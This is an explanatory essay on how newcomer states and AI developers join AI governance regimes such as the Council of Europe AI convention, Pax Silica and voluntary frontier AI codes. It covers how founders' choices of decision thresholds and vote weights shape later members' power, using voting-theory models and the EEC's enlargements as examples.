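# How New States and Developers Join AI Governance Regimes: Timing and Voting Rules

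## What joining a governance regime involves

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin when a few governments or companies agree on a text, and others join later. India, for example, signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on supply chains for chips and AI, in February 2026. It had neither signed nor taken part when the declaration appeared in December 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). By CIOL's (2026) count, seven countries had launched the declaration and three more had joined before India signed. PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) describes a separate addendum with Washington that covers what was specific to India.

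Scholars of international relations use the term "regime" for a set of rules, the members bound by them, and a procedure for deciding on them. A regime may be a treaty, an organisation or a voluntary code. A founding member joined at the start or before a stated date, and sometimes has rights that later members lack. A newcomer is a state or company that joins after others have set the rules. An incumbent is anyone who is already a member when another state or company applies. India, for example, was a newcomer to Pax Silica in February 2026 and is an incumbent in relation to later applicants.

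How much a newcomer can change a regime depends largely on choices the founders made before it joined. They decided how many votes a proposal needs, how many votes each member holds, whether anyone has a veto, and what an applicant must accept to join. They made these choices at different times, and different people voted each time.

### From negotiation to amendment

Treaties show the sequence most clearly, because international law has names for the steps. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) distinguishes a negotiating state, which helped draw up and adopt the text, from a party, which has accepted the treaty as binding and for which it is in force. A state can negotiate a treaty without becoming a party to it, or become a party to a treaty it did not negotiate.

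Only the states that negotiate a treaty vote on its text, so a state that joins later has no say in the text or the rule for adopting it. By default, the Vienna Convention requires every participating state to consent to the final text. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, and the same majority can choose a different rule. If 60 states vote, for example, 40 can adopt a text that the other 20 oppose.

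Influence over a regime's rules does not depend only on votes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), all 46 had a vote in the negotiating committee, while observer states, companies and civil society groups had none. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although neither was one of the 46. The Commission had the backing of the EU's 27 member states, a majority of the committee. The United States had no vote but still won the point it cared about most, which was that each government may choose how far to apply the treaty to private companies. It won because it had made clear that it could not sign otherwise, and the others wanted its signature.

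According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining started only in the spring of 2023. Even at this stage, a participant can slow negotiations, which a state waiting to join cannot do.

Each state decides for itself whether to sign, without a collective vote. Under most modern treaties, signing commits a state to little beyond not undercutting the treaty's purpose while it considers whether to ratify. But the founders choose who may sign. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is open for signature to the Council's members, the EU, and the non-member states that helped write it, so other states must join by another route.

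Ratification is the act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding. The vote takes place domestically, usually in a parliament, and other members can do little except wait, possibly for a long time. The status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU, in May 2026.

A treaty enters into force, and begins to bind its parties, usually after a stated number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention requires five, at least three of them from Council members, and enters into force a little over three months later. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so at least four more are needed. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the "first Party", but the convention does not yet have any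 parties in the Vienna Convention's sense.

The parties then meet and adopt rules of procedure, which set who may speak, how many members make a quorum, and how many votes carry a proposal. Under the Council of Europe treaty, the Conference of the Parties adopts its rules within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. It does so by consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. As few as five parties could therefore set the voting rules for everyone who joins later. A signatory still waiting for its parliament's approval has no vote as a party, however large its AI industry. On the present record, that would apply to the United States, Britain and Japan.

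Accession means joining an existing regime on terms that others have already negotiated. If there is a vote on admission, only existing members take part. Some regimes accept any state that applies, while others admit states by invitation, as this convention does for those that did not help draft it. A state that accedes is as legally bound as one that ratified, though it missed the earlier stages of the process.

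Finally, a newcomer might hope to make up for what it missed by amending the treaty. Any party to the Council of Europe convention may propose a change. The Committee of Ministers, on which the governments of all 46 Council members sit, must then approve it, and after that every party must accept it. Council members therefore take part in approving amendments even if they never joined the treaty. Japan or Uruguay, as parties, would have no seat on the committee but could veto an amendment at the final step.

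### Ordinary decisions and decisions about the rules

Members of a regime make two kinds of decisions. Ordinary decisions, such as approving a budget, publishing guidance or accepting a report, apply the existing rules. Other decisions change the rules, including who may join, how many votes each member has, and what the treaty requires. Founders commonly set a higher decision threshold (the share of votes a proposal needs) for rule changes than for ordinary decisions. Entrenchment means making it harder to change a rule than to make an ordinary decision.

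Suppose a regime has 30 members with one vote each. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which is 16 votes, and amendments must be unanimous. Six new members then join and always vote together. A simple majority is now 19 of 36 votes, so the six can win an ordinary vote with the support of 13 incumbents, but they need all 30 to amend the treaty. If the founders had set the amendment threshold at two-thirds, or 24 of 36 votes, the newcomers would need 18 incumbents.

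A blocking minority is a group with enough votes to stop a decision. In the same example, a two-thirds rule means it takes 11 members out of 30, or 13 out of 36. Voting weight is the number or share of votes a member holds. Each founder's share falls from 3.3% to 2.8% when the six join, which is called dilution. Voting power is how often a member's vote can change the outcome. If one member holds 60% of the votes, another holds 40%, and a simple majority decides, the smaller member has no voting power despite its weight.

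Under unanimity, each of the six newcomers also gets a veto over amendments. This can be a large benefit, because the founders can no longer rewrite the treaty against them. But a veto can only block changes, so it is most useful to members who like the current text, and these tend to be the founders who wrote it.

Adopting rules of procedure counts as a decision about the rules, even though a first meeting may approve them quickly and with little debate. The Council of Europe convention does not specify how many votes are needed to change its rules of procedure later, so the first parties will presumably decide that too.

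### States and developers

Most members of international regimes are states, but AI also has powerful private actors. The most important are frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest current capability. Rules can come to apply to a developer in two ways, and a developer that joins late is in a different position under each.

One way a regime can bind a company is through the company's government. The United Nations convention on treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, so a company cannot be a party to one. Instead, the government ratifies the treaty and then passes or applies a domestic law, which the company has to obey. Governments may do this differently under the same treaty. The Council of Europe convention covers public authorities and the companies working for them. For other private activity, each party has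 to address the risks but can choose how, and must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database records three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU will use its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", a phrase that leaves its method open.

On this route a developer can lobby but never has a vote, even if it was there from the start. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that even where companies and other groups sit in on international talks about AI, states still decide the agenda, the content of the text and how to carry it out. Companies did not seem very concerned about this in the Council of Europe talks. Hoxtell reports that their representatives saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them, and that their attendance fell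 sharply once a working draft came out in July 2023.

A developer can also join directly by signing a voluntary code in its own name, without waiting for a parliament's approval or a set number of ratifications. Sixteen companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when the UK and South Korean governments announced them in Seoul in May 2024, and more signed later. Such commitments are not enforceable in court, though a related law may be. Independent experts wrote the code described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing it is optional and makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

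### The regimes and proposals so far

The field is crowded, and much of it is non-binding. Besides Pax Silica, the Council of Europe convention and the two codes above, the main items are these:

- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a set of AI Principles that its 38 members, ten other states and the EU have adopted.
- UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, which applies to all 194 of its members.
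- The UN General Assembly agreed a Global Digital Compact in 2024, a broad political text on digital technology that covers AI.
- The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, is a regional law rather than a treaty, and it binds companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they come from.
- A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and has produced declarations by governments as well as the Seoul commitments.
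- The REAIM summits deal with military uses of AI and have issued a call to action.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, gained 29 founding members at a ceremony in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).
- Researchers have proposed many further bodies, some modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and have drafted treaties that would limit frontier AI; Natorski cites a survey that mapped 47 proposals for new institutions.

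### Why timing matters so much for AI

The set of leading developers can change within a year or two. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. That December, DeepSeek, then a little-known start-up, and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic text with similar promises and in places identical wording. In January 2025, eight months after Seoul, DeepSeek released one of the world's best open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. As of late 2026, the strongest such models are Chinese. Neither DeepSeek nor its rival Moonshot is on the European Commission's list of companies that have signed its code.

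Treaties develop more slowly than the AI industry. The Council of Europe made AI a priority in July 2019 and opened its convention for signature in September 2024. DeepSeek was founded between those dates, in 2023. Two years after the convention opened, it was still well short of the ratifications it needs. This pace is not unusual. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980, and it still supplies the basic rules for treaties. Terms that founding states write into an AI treaty could easily outlast several generations of leading companies.

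Fast turnover among developers is a bigger problem for company codes than for treaties, because the leading states change more slowly than the leading companies. The United States and China led in AI when the Council of Europe started work on its AI treaty, and they still do. A treaty that included both would cover DeepSeek through the Chinese government, regardless of when the company was founded. The larger problem for treaties is missing states, such as China, which took no part in the Council of Europe talks.

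Drafters can also try to write rules that will stay relevant as AI changes. For this reason, the Council of Europe convention sets out general principles and avoids naming particular technologies. A newcomer loses less by being unable to amend such a text. But general principles have to be interpreted, and the convention's Conference of the Parties makes recommendations on how. The rules of procedure that the Conference's first members adopt will then matter more, because they determine how many votes a recommendation needs.

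## Choosing the decision threshold before others join

The first parties to a regime have to choose a decision threshold. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of that choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), mainly in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (available on Econlib). They take the viewpoint of one member who will live under the rule for years and expects it to have two kinds of drawbacks.

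Some decisions will go against a member's interests. If any single member could act for the whole group, each would choose whatever suited it and leave the others to share the burden. This harm shrinks as more members have to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity because each member can veto decisions that harm it. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, and some good deals never get made. These losses grow with the number who must agree, and they grow steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten and one member demands too much for its vote, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all ten, every member can hold out for large concessions.

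The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm from bad decisions and the burden of bargaining. Suppose a member of a ten-state regime puts the harm at 30 under a 60% threshold, 12 under 80% and 0 under unanimity, and the burden of bargaining at 10, 20 and 60. The totals are 40, 32 and 60, so it should want 80%. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a simple majority. They expected a sensible member to want different thresholds for different subjects, and near-unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights. By that reasoning, a state would want near-unanimity for letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and a far lower threshold for approving a reporting form.

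In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that bargaining costs under any given threshold rise with total membership, since a simple majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000. If newcomers double the bargaining costs in the ten-state example but leave the expected harm unchanged, the totals become 50, 52 and 120, and the best threshold drops from 80% to 60%. So the right threshold for the founders may well be too high for the larger group they hope to become.

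That holds only if the newcomers resemble the founders. Newcomers with very different interests also raise the expected harm, which pushes the best threshold back up. Buchanan and Tullock thought that sharply divided groups would find near-unanimity too hard to reach but would accept nothing less, so they should decide fewer things together. An AI regime that included both the United States and China might well be in this position.

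### Founders who know where they stand

Buchanan and Tullock expected founders to choose fairly impartial rules even if they cared only about themselves. In *The Rule of Unanimity* they describe the person choosing as "wholly uncertain" about his later role. He will win some votes and lose others but cannot tell which, so he picks the rule that does best on average. They compare this to players settling the rules of a game before anyone knows whom each rule will help.

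They also said the argument fails when a dominant group knows it is dominant, because such a group would never, on economic grounds alone, choose rules that give weaker members an equal part. The United States and China know that they lead in AI and that limits on frontier developers would fall on their own companies. Each therefore has a reason to want a high threshold for such limits, or a veto, while a state with no frontier developer has a reason to want a low threshold.

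Companies are less sure of their position than states are, as DeepSeek's sudden rise showed. A developer that leads today might sensibly want rules it could accept if it fell to fifth place, so the argument for impartiality works better for a company code than for a treaty. Buchanan and Tullock similarly conceded that the argument regains some strength where members can move between groups, because coalitions there tend not to last.

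Newcomers have a more basic objection. Buchanan and Tullock listed six conditions that must all hold before a self-interested member will back a partisan rule, and conceded that the first four may often hold. The sixth is that everyone agrees to the rule, and they relied on the losers to refuse. But states absent from the founding cannot refuse at that point. They can only decline to join later, which may worry the founders a great deal or not at all.

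### The same threshold in a larger group

Suppose five founders each independently support a proposal with probability 0.6. Four newcomers then join, and each supports it with probability 0.4. The table gives the chance that the proposal passes. The last column assumes that the newcomers also support it with probability 0.6.

| Threshold | Five founders | Nine members, newcomers at 0.4 | Nine members, newcomers at 0.6 |
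|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (3 of 5, then 5 of 9) | 68% | 53% | 73% |
| Two-thirds (4 of 5, then 6 of 9) | 34% | 27% | 48% |
| Unanimity (5 of 5, then 9 of 9) | 7.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The chance of reaching unanimity is 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.002. For each of the other rows, the chance is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of votes that reaches the threshold.

Under simple majority, the chance of passing falls from 68% to 53% entirely because the newcomers hold different views. With like-minded newcomers it would have risen, because a larger group is more likely to produce a majority that matches its members' general leaning. Under unanimity, the chance falls from 7.8% to 1.0% even if all four newcomers are as keen as the founders, so founders who rely on unanimity should expect more deadlock as the group grows.

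Rounding affects the two-thirds row. Two-thirds of five is 3.33, so the five founders need four votes, or 80%. Two-thirds of nine is exactly six, or 67%. The required share of votes therefore fell when the newcomers joined, which reduced their effect.

The founders might have written the same requirement as "four votes", "two-thirds", "three-quarters" or "80%", since each means four votes in a group of five. With nine members, these wordings require four, six, seven and eight votes, and the proposal passes with a probability of 77%, 27%, 10% and 2% respectively. Drafters can therefore make later proposals much easier or harder to pass through their choice of wording, deliberately if they expect the group to grow and by accident if they don't.

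Once four newcomers join, the five founders can still pass anything they all agree on under a simple majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, they need at least one newcomer's vote, and the four newcomers can block any proposal if they vote together.

The four newcomers might well vote together, in which case the assumption of independent votes is wrong. If they always vote as a bloc, and the bloc votes yes with probability 0.4, a proposal has a 44% chance of passing under simple majority, 37% under two-thirds and 3.1% under unanimity. The chance under two-thirds is then slightly higher than before they joined. Sponsors also trim real proposals during negotiation until they have the votes, so the percentages are a better guide to how hard sponsors must work than to how many proposals will pass.

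### Thresholds that survive a vote on themselves

Members can also vote on the threshold itself. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; journal version 2004), Barbera and Jackson asked which thresholds would survive such a vote. They call a threshold of *s* votes self-stable if no alternative has the *s* supporters needed to replace it.

In the model, each member knows roughly how often it will favour change, but not how it will see each future proposal. It wants the group's decisions to match its own view as often as possible. Its ideal threshold is therefore the smallest number of yes votes at which it would more likely than not be among those voting yes. Members that favour change more often than the others have lower ideal thresholds.

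If all members are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is self-stable. It is the only self-stable rule when the number of members is odd; when the number is even, requiring exactly half the votes is also self-stable. This is true even if every member opposes 99 proposals in 100, because when members are alike, each is more likely to be on the larger side of any split and so wants the larger side to win.

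Later summaries sometimes omit the condition that members must be alike. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, reports the theorem as if simple majority were the only stable threshold whenever the same rule governs ordinary decisions and changes to the rule. The original theorem limits that conclusion to members who are equally likely to favour change. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, four of ten members almost always oppose change and six almost always favour it. The stable thresholds there are seven and eight votes, not the simple majority of six.

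Some groups have no stable threshold, and newcomers can turn a stable group into one of these. Barbera and Jackson kept membership fixed, but one of their examples can be read as a case of entry. Three founders each favour change half the time, and because they are alike, a threshold of two votes out of three is stable. Two states that are more cautious then join, favouring change with probabilities of 3/8 and 3/16. The founders' ideal threshold is now two votes out of five, and the newcomers' ideals are three and four. The three founders can lower a threshold of three to two, but the two newcomers can then raise it back to three. A threshold of four is also unstable because four of the five members prefer three, and one and five are unstable because nobody wants them.

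This cycle can occur only if the threshold is below half, which lets a minority rewrite the rules. Barbera and Jackson prove that if a group bans such thresholds, at least one of the remaining thresholds is always stable. Most founders would ban them anyway, because they would let half the members adopt a measure and the other half repeal it the next day.

The nine-member group in the table starts with simple majority, but its stable threshold is six votes. Before the four newcomers join, three votes out of five is stable. After they join, simple majority takes five votes out of nine, while each founder's ideal threshold is four and each newcomer's is six. The five founders have just enough votes to lower the threshold to four. If they do, the four newcomers can then raise it to six. It stays at six because the founders are one vote short of lowering it again.

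Lowering the threshold to four at first raises each founder's chance of getting its way by about 2 percentage points, but once the newcomers have responded, each founder is about 8 points worse off than under simple majority. Founders who thought one move ahead would not change the rule. Gafni tested voters who do think ahead, in groups of four and five, and found that they keep some rules that short-sighted voters would change.

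### Making the rules harder to change

The usual way to prevent such changes is to entrench the threshold. Barbera and Jackson prove that requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule is stable in every group. At least one member will not want a threshold higher than simple majority and at least one will not want a lower one, so no change can win everyone's support.

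Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the decision threshold is often enough to protect it. In the nine-member group, two-thirds means six votes, so neither the five founders nor the four newcomers can change the threshold alone. But the requirement can fail when most members lean the same way. Barbera and Jackson give the example of a 16-member group in which 11 members almost always favour change. All 11 would like to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a simple majority, and they have the votes to do it because 11 is just over two-thirds of 16.

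A high threshold offers little protection if a smaller majority can change it. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement by ballot measure. In 2000, a proposal to lower the threshold to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote. The parties to an AI treaty could make the same mistake by setting a high threshold for recommendations in their rules of procedure and letting a simple majority amend those rules.

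Under Article IX of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) founding agreement, members must first seek consensus and otherwise decide by a majority of votes cast, with one vote each and higher thresholds for certain matters. Under Article X, a change to either article takes effect only when every member has accepted it. On paper, this is close to the combination that Barbera and Jackson found stable in every group. States that join later have the same veto over these changes as those that were members when the WTO opened in 1995. More than 160 members now hold that veto, so the two articles are unlikely ever to change.

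Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones. In the nine-member group, thresholds of four, five and six votes are all stable if changing them requires all nine members to agree. If the founders write their preferred threshold of four into the text before the newcomers join, the newcomers cannot change it without every founder's consent.

Gafni's December 2025 paper strengthens this point. Barbera and Jackson considered only rules that give every member an equal vote, while Gafni also lets members propose unequal ones. Suppose members are as likely to support as to oppose any proposal, and a member with nothing to gain or lose from a new rule may vote either way. Then the only rule certain to last is dictatorship, in which one member decides everything. For any other rule, Gafni shows how to build a replacement that no member of a group able to adopt it has a reason to oppose.

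That result depends heavily on what indifferent members do. If they stick with the existing rule, other rules survive, including one in which a single member has a veto but needs a partner to pass anything. The result also assumes that members can propose any voting system they like, which diplomats rarely do. Gafni had in mind organisations that run on blockchain software, where rewriting the rules is easier.

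In Gafni's model, requiring unanimity for changes to the voting rule makes simple majority stable again, as long as the number of members is odd. But it also stabilizes rules that give votes only to some of the members, if the number of voters is odd. For example, five founders could keep all the votes in a regime of nine, and the four newcomers could not change this without the founders' consent.

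Even if changing the decision threshold requires unanimity, members may all agree to lower it. Suppose there are 30 states in three groups of ten, and every proposal helps two groups and hurts the third. If a proposal needs more than 20 votes, nothing passes, and each state gets the outcome it wants a third of the time. If the threshold is lowered to 20, everything passes, and each state gets what it wants two-thirds of the time, so all 30 would vote for the change. Founders who set a very high threshold for ordinary decisions may later want to lower it themselves.

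Gafni also doubts that a separate rule for changes offers much protection in practice. Whoever controls ordinary decisions controls budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and may be able to use these to make the higher threshold ineffective. The WTO's experience partly supports this, although its threshold rose in practice. Its members settle nearly everything by consensus and almost never vote, so the working threshold is far above the simple majority in Article IX, and this happened without an amendment to the article.

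### What founders have chosen

Founders of international organisations have chosen different voting rules. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. According to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, about 45% of organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity, and 20% weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. These figures are approximate. Forethought calls its overview a rough note, and many organisations use different rules for different bodies and subjects. The majority group also combines simple majorities with two-thirds and other special majorities, so the figures do not show how high a threshold founders usually set.

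Blake and Payton found that smaller organisations, and those concerned with security, are more likely to use unanimity. They found no significant effect from how democratic the founding members were. The finding on size fits Buchanan and Tullock's expectation that small groups can work with more demanding thresholds. But these findings should worry anyone founding an AI regime, because a handful of governments that treat AI as a security matter have two reasons to begin with unanimity, the threshold that works least well as membership grows.

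Theory does not clearly predict which threshold such a group would choose. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting rules in international organisations*, argue that all the major voting systems are controversial and unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of letting a group decide efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests. According to Forethought's summary, they expect lower thresholds where members are alike, and lower thresholds in organisations of rich states than in mixed or poorer ones. On that reasoning, a club of rich allies should choose a threshold well below unanimity. Yet NATO and the OECD, which are about as close to such clubs as any large organisation, both decide by unanimity.

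Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting as a solution. Members would buy votes on each issue, and the total price would be the square of the number bought, so one vote would cost one unit, two would cost four, and three would cost nine. A state that cared a lot about one proposal could then outweigh several that cared a little. Posner and Sykes admit that the idea may be too new or unusual to put into practice.

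Founders have been more consistent about which decisions need the most votes. In Forethought's survey, the strictest thresholds usually apply to money, security and amendments. The International Monetary Fund requires 70% of votes for investment decisions and 85% for amendments. ITER, the international nuclear fusion project, may be the closest precedent for an AI regime, since its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. Its votes are weighted, with the EU holding about 45%, but members must agree unanimously to change how they share costs, to amend the agreement or to admit a new member.

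## How a new member changes the voting power of the rest

When members hold unequal votes, as at ITER, a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its voting power. Voting power depends on the totals that the other members' votes can add up to. A new member changes those totals, so it can raise the voting power of some existing members and lower that of others.

### Measuring voting power

Suppose member A has three votes, members B and C have two each, and a proposal needs five of the seven. A can pass it with either B or C, but B and C together have only four votes. A therefore has a veto, which is not obvious from its 43% of the votes.

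The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this by looking at winning coalitions, meaning groups with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the proposal would fail without it. If dᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which member i is decisive, and there are n members, its index is

βᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The winning coalitions here are AB, AC and ABC. A is decisive in all three, B only in AB, and C only in AC, which makes five decisive positions. The indices for A, B and C are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, or 60%, 20% and 20%.

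Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different index in 1954. They imagined members joining the "yes" side one at a time. The member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal, and the index is the share of all possible orderings in which that happens:

φᵢ = (orderings in which i is pivotal) / n!

Three members can line up in 3! = 6 ways. B is pivotal in the order ABC, C is pivotal in ACB, and A is pivotal in the other four (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA). A's index is therefore 4/6 (67%), and B and C each have an index of 1/6 (17%).

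The two indices usually give similar results, but Felsenthal and Machover (2003) argue in *A Priori Voting Power* that the indices rest on different ideas of power. Shapley and Shubik's index estimates a member's share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides. Banzhaf's measures a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. A regime that votes on safety rules is closer to Banzhaf's idea, while one that votes on who gets computing time may be closer to Shapley and Shubik's.

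Members' scores on both indices always add up to 100%, which makes the indices unreliable for comparing power before and after a change. If three members have one vote each, each scores 33% under both simple majority and unanimity. Yet each can change the result in half of all possible votes under simple majority and in only a quarter under unanimity. For such comparisons, Felsenthal and Machover recommend an older measure by the British scientist Lionel Penrose, dᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that a member is decisive if every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. In the earlier example with A, B and C, it is 75% for A and 25% each for B and C.

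### Adding a fourth member

Now D joins with one vote, and nobody else's votes change. The table gives each member's chance of being decisive under different thresholds.

| Threshold | A (3 votes) | B and C (2 votes each) | D (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before D joins: 4 of 7 | 50% | 50% | – |
| Before D joins: 5 of 7 | 75% | 25% | – |
| After D joins: 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| After D joins: 6 of 8 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
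| After D joins: 7 of 8 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| After D joins: 8 of 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If the threshold stays at five votes, B and C gain power even though their share of the votes falls from 29% to 25% each. Together with D, they can now pass a proposal without A, so A loses its veto. If the founders had set the threshold at a simple majority, it would have risen from four votes to five when D joined, and A would have gained power instead.

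An incumbent's voting power can rise when others join, even though its votes are then a smaller share of the total. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, called this the paradox of new members. They found real cases in the US Electoral College, after new states joined the union, and in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU.

D's own power varies just as oddly. With a threshold of six, D has as much power as B or C, which each have twice its votes. With a threshold of seven it has none, because the other three hold exactly seven votes and no proposal can pass without all of them. Under unanimity D has a veto, although its figure of 12.5% suggests very little power. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman addressed this problem by measuring the power to block proposals separately from the power to pass them. By his measures, D under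 unanimity can block everything that would otherwise pass, but can turn only one in 15 of the failing vote combinations into a passing one.

Existing members can gain voting power when another joins, even if every member has one vote. Suppose the first five parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention adopted a two-thirds threshold, or four votes out of five. Each party would be decisive 25% of the time. If a sixth joined, four votes would still be enough, and each party would be decisive 31% of the time. With a seventh, the threshold would rise to five votes and each would be decisive 23% of the time.

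In *The Paradox of New Members*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007) tested Brams and Affuso's example on 160 students in Nottingham, who bargained in small groups over how to divide 120 points. When five votes were needed both before and after D joined, B and C each earned an average of 25 points before and 30 after. When only four votes had been needed before D joined, A's average rose from 41 to 53. B, C and D shut A out in only 12% of games, so B and C seem to have gained mostly because the threat of doing so let them ask A for more.

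### Luxembourg in 1958 and 1973

The EEC began in 1958 with six members and took certain decisions by weighted vote. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. In 1973 the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined. The older members' votes increased by a factor of 2.5, except for Luxembourg's, which doubled. The new threshold was 41 of 58 votes, which kept the required share at about 71%. The weights below come from Felsenthal and Machover, and each cell gives the 1958 figure followed by the 1973 one.

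| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Chance of being decisive | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4, 10 | 23.5%, 17.2% | 31.3%, 20.7% | 23.8%, 16.7% | 23.3%, 17.9% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2, 5 | 11.8%, 8.6% | 18.8%, 11.3% | 14.3%, 9.1% | 15.0%, 8.1% |
| Luxembourg | 1, 2 | 5.9%, 3.4% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 1.6% | 0%, 1.0% |
| United Kingdom | –, 10 | –, 17.2% | –, 20.7% | –, 16.7% | –, 17.9% |
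| Denmark, Ireland (each) | –, 3 | –, 5.2% | –, 8.2% | –, 6.6% | –, 5.7% |

Luxembourg had zero voting power in 1958 because its single vote could matter only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Each of them had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11.

Luxembourg had no power at the threshold of 12 votes, but raising or lowering the threshold by one would have given it as much power as Belgium, which had twice its votes. Each country would have been decisive 18.8% of the time at a threshold of 11 and 12.5% of the time at 13.

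In 1973 Luxembourg could turn a defeat into a victory if the other eight states had 39 or 40 votes in favour. No combination of their votes added up to 39, and five added up to 40. In one, all four large states voted yes and everyone else voted no. In the other four, three of the large states voted yes with Belgium and the Netherlands. Five of the 256 possible combinations is 2%, which is still very little but more than zero. *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers* (Montero, 2010) points out that Luxembourg's second vote made no difference, because the same groups of countries would have won if it had kept only one.

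The next enlargement is easier to interpret because no incumbent's votes changed. Greece joined in 1981 with five votes, and the threshold rose to 45 of 63, again about 71%. Luxembourg's chance of being decisive rose from 2.0% to 5.1%. Denmark's and Ireland's fell from 8.2% to 5.1%, so with three votes each they had no more power than Luxembourg had with two. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating weights, and nothing in the figures suggests that anyone intended them.

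Montero also modelled the same countries bargaining over a fixed budget, with one of them chosen at random to make each offer. In this model, Luxembourg gains in 1973 but loses in 1981, when the larger members gain very slightly. The paradox therefore appears under both methods, but which members gain depends on the method, so a government should be wary of relying on one index to predict who will benefit from an enlargement.

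### How often it happens

The paradox is common in small bodies. Suppose three members hold random shares of the votes, a simple majority decides, and a newcomer joins with the average of their votes. Calculation over the possible shares shows that at least one incumbent gains power in exactly half of all cases. Five in six of these are not very surprising, because one incumbent had a majority on its own and the newcomer ends it, which gives some power to an incumbent that had none. In the rest, the three incumbents had equal power and the largest becomes more powerful than the other two.

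Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The Inevitability of the "Paradox of Redistribution"*, studied a related case in which the membership stays the same but the votes are reallocated. They simulated random reallocations and checked whether any member lost votes but gained power, or the reverse. With a simple majority rule, this happened in about 6% of trials with three members and about 30% with six. They also proved that in any body of six or more members, whatever its threshold, some reallocation would give a member fewer votes but a higher Banzhaf index.

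Real reallocations are rarely as drastic as random ones. Fischer and Schotter do report a real case from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where 38 countries' Banzhaf indices rose even though their voting weights were cut. But the IMF planned to raise its threshold from 80% to 85% at the same time, and Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the Banzhaf index to compare power under two different rules. Some of the 38 may have gained only relative to other members, while every member became less likely to change a result.

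According to Fischer and Schotter, Joseph Raanan proved in 1976 that the paradox arises under any voting power index that meets four reasonable conditions. Later calculations for small and medium-sized bodies showed that it was far from rare, but that the average gain in medium-sized ones was small enough to raise doubts about its practical importance. For the founders of a regime with 30 members, an incumbent's small gain in power probably matters less than the risk of giving a newcomer votes that can never affect an outcome.

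### Votes that never count

A member with votes but no power is called a dummy. In *On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*, Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013) calculated how often random voting weights produce a dummy and found the probability surprisingly high when there are few members. A regime has few members just after its founding, when the first newcomers arrive.

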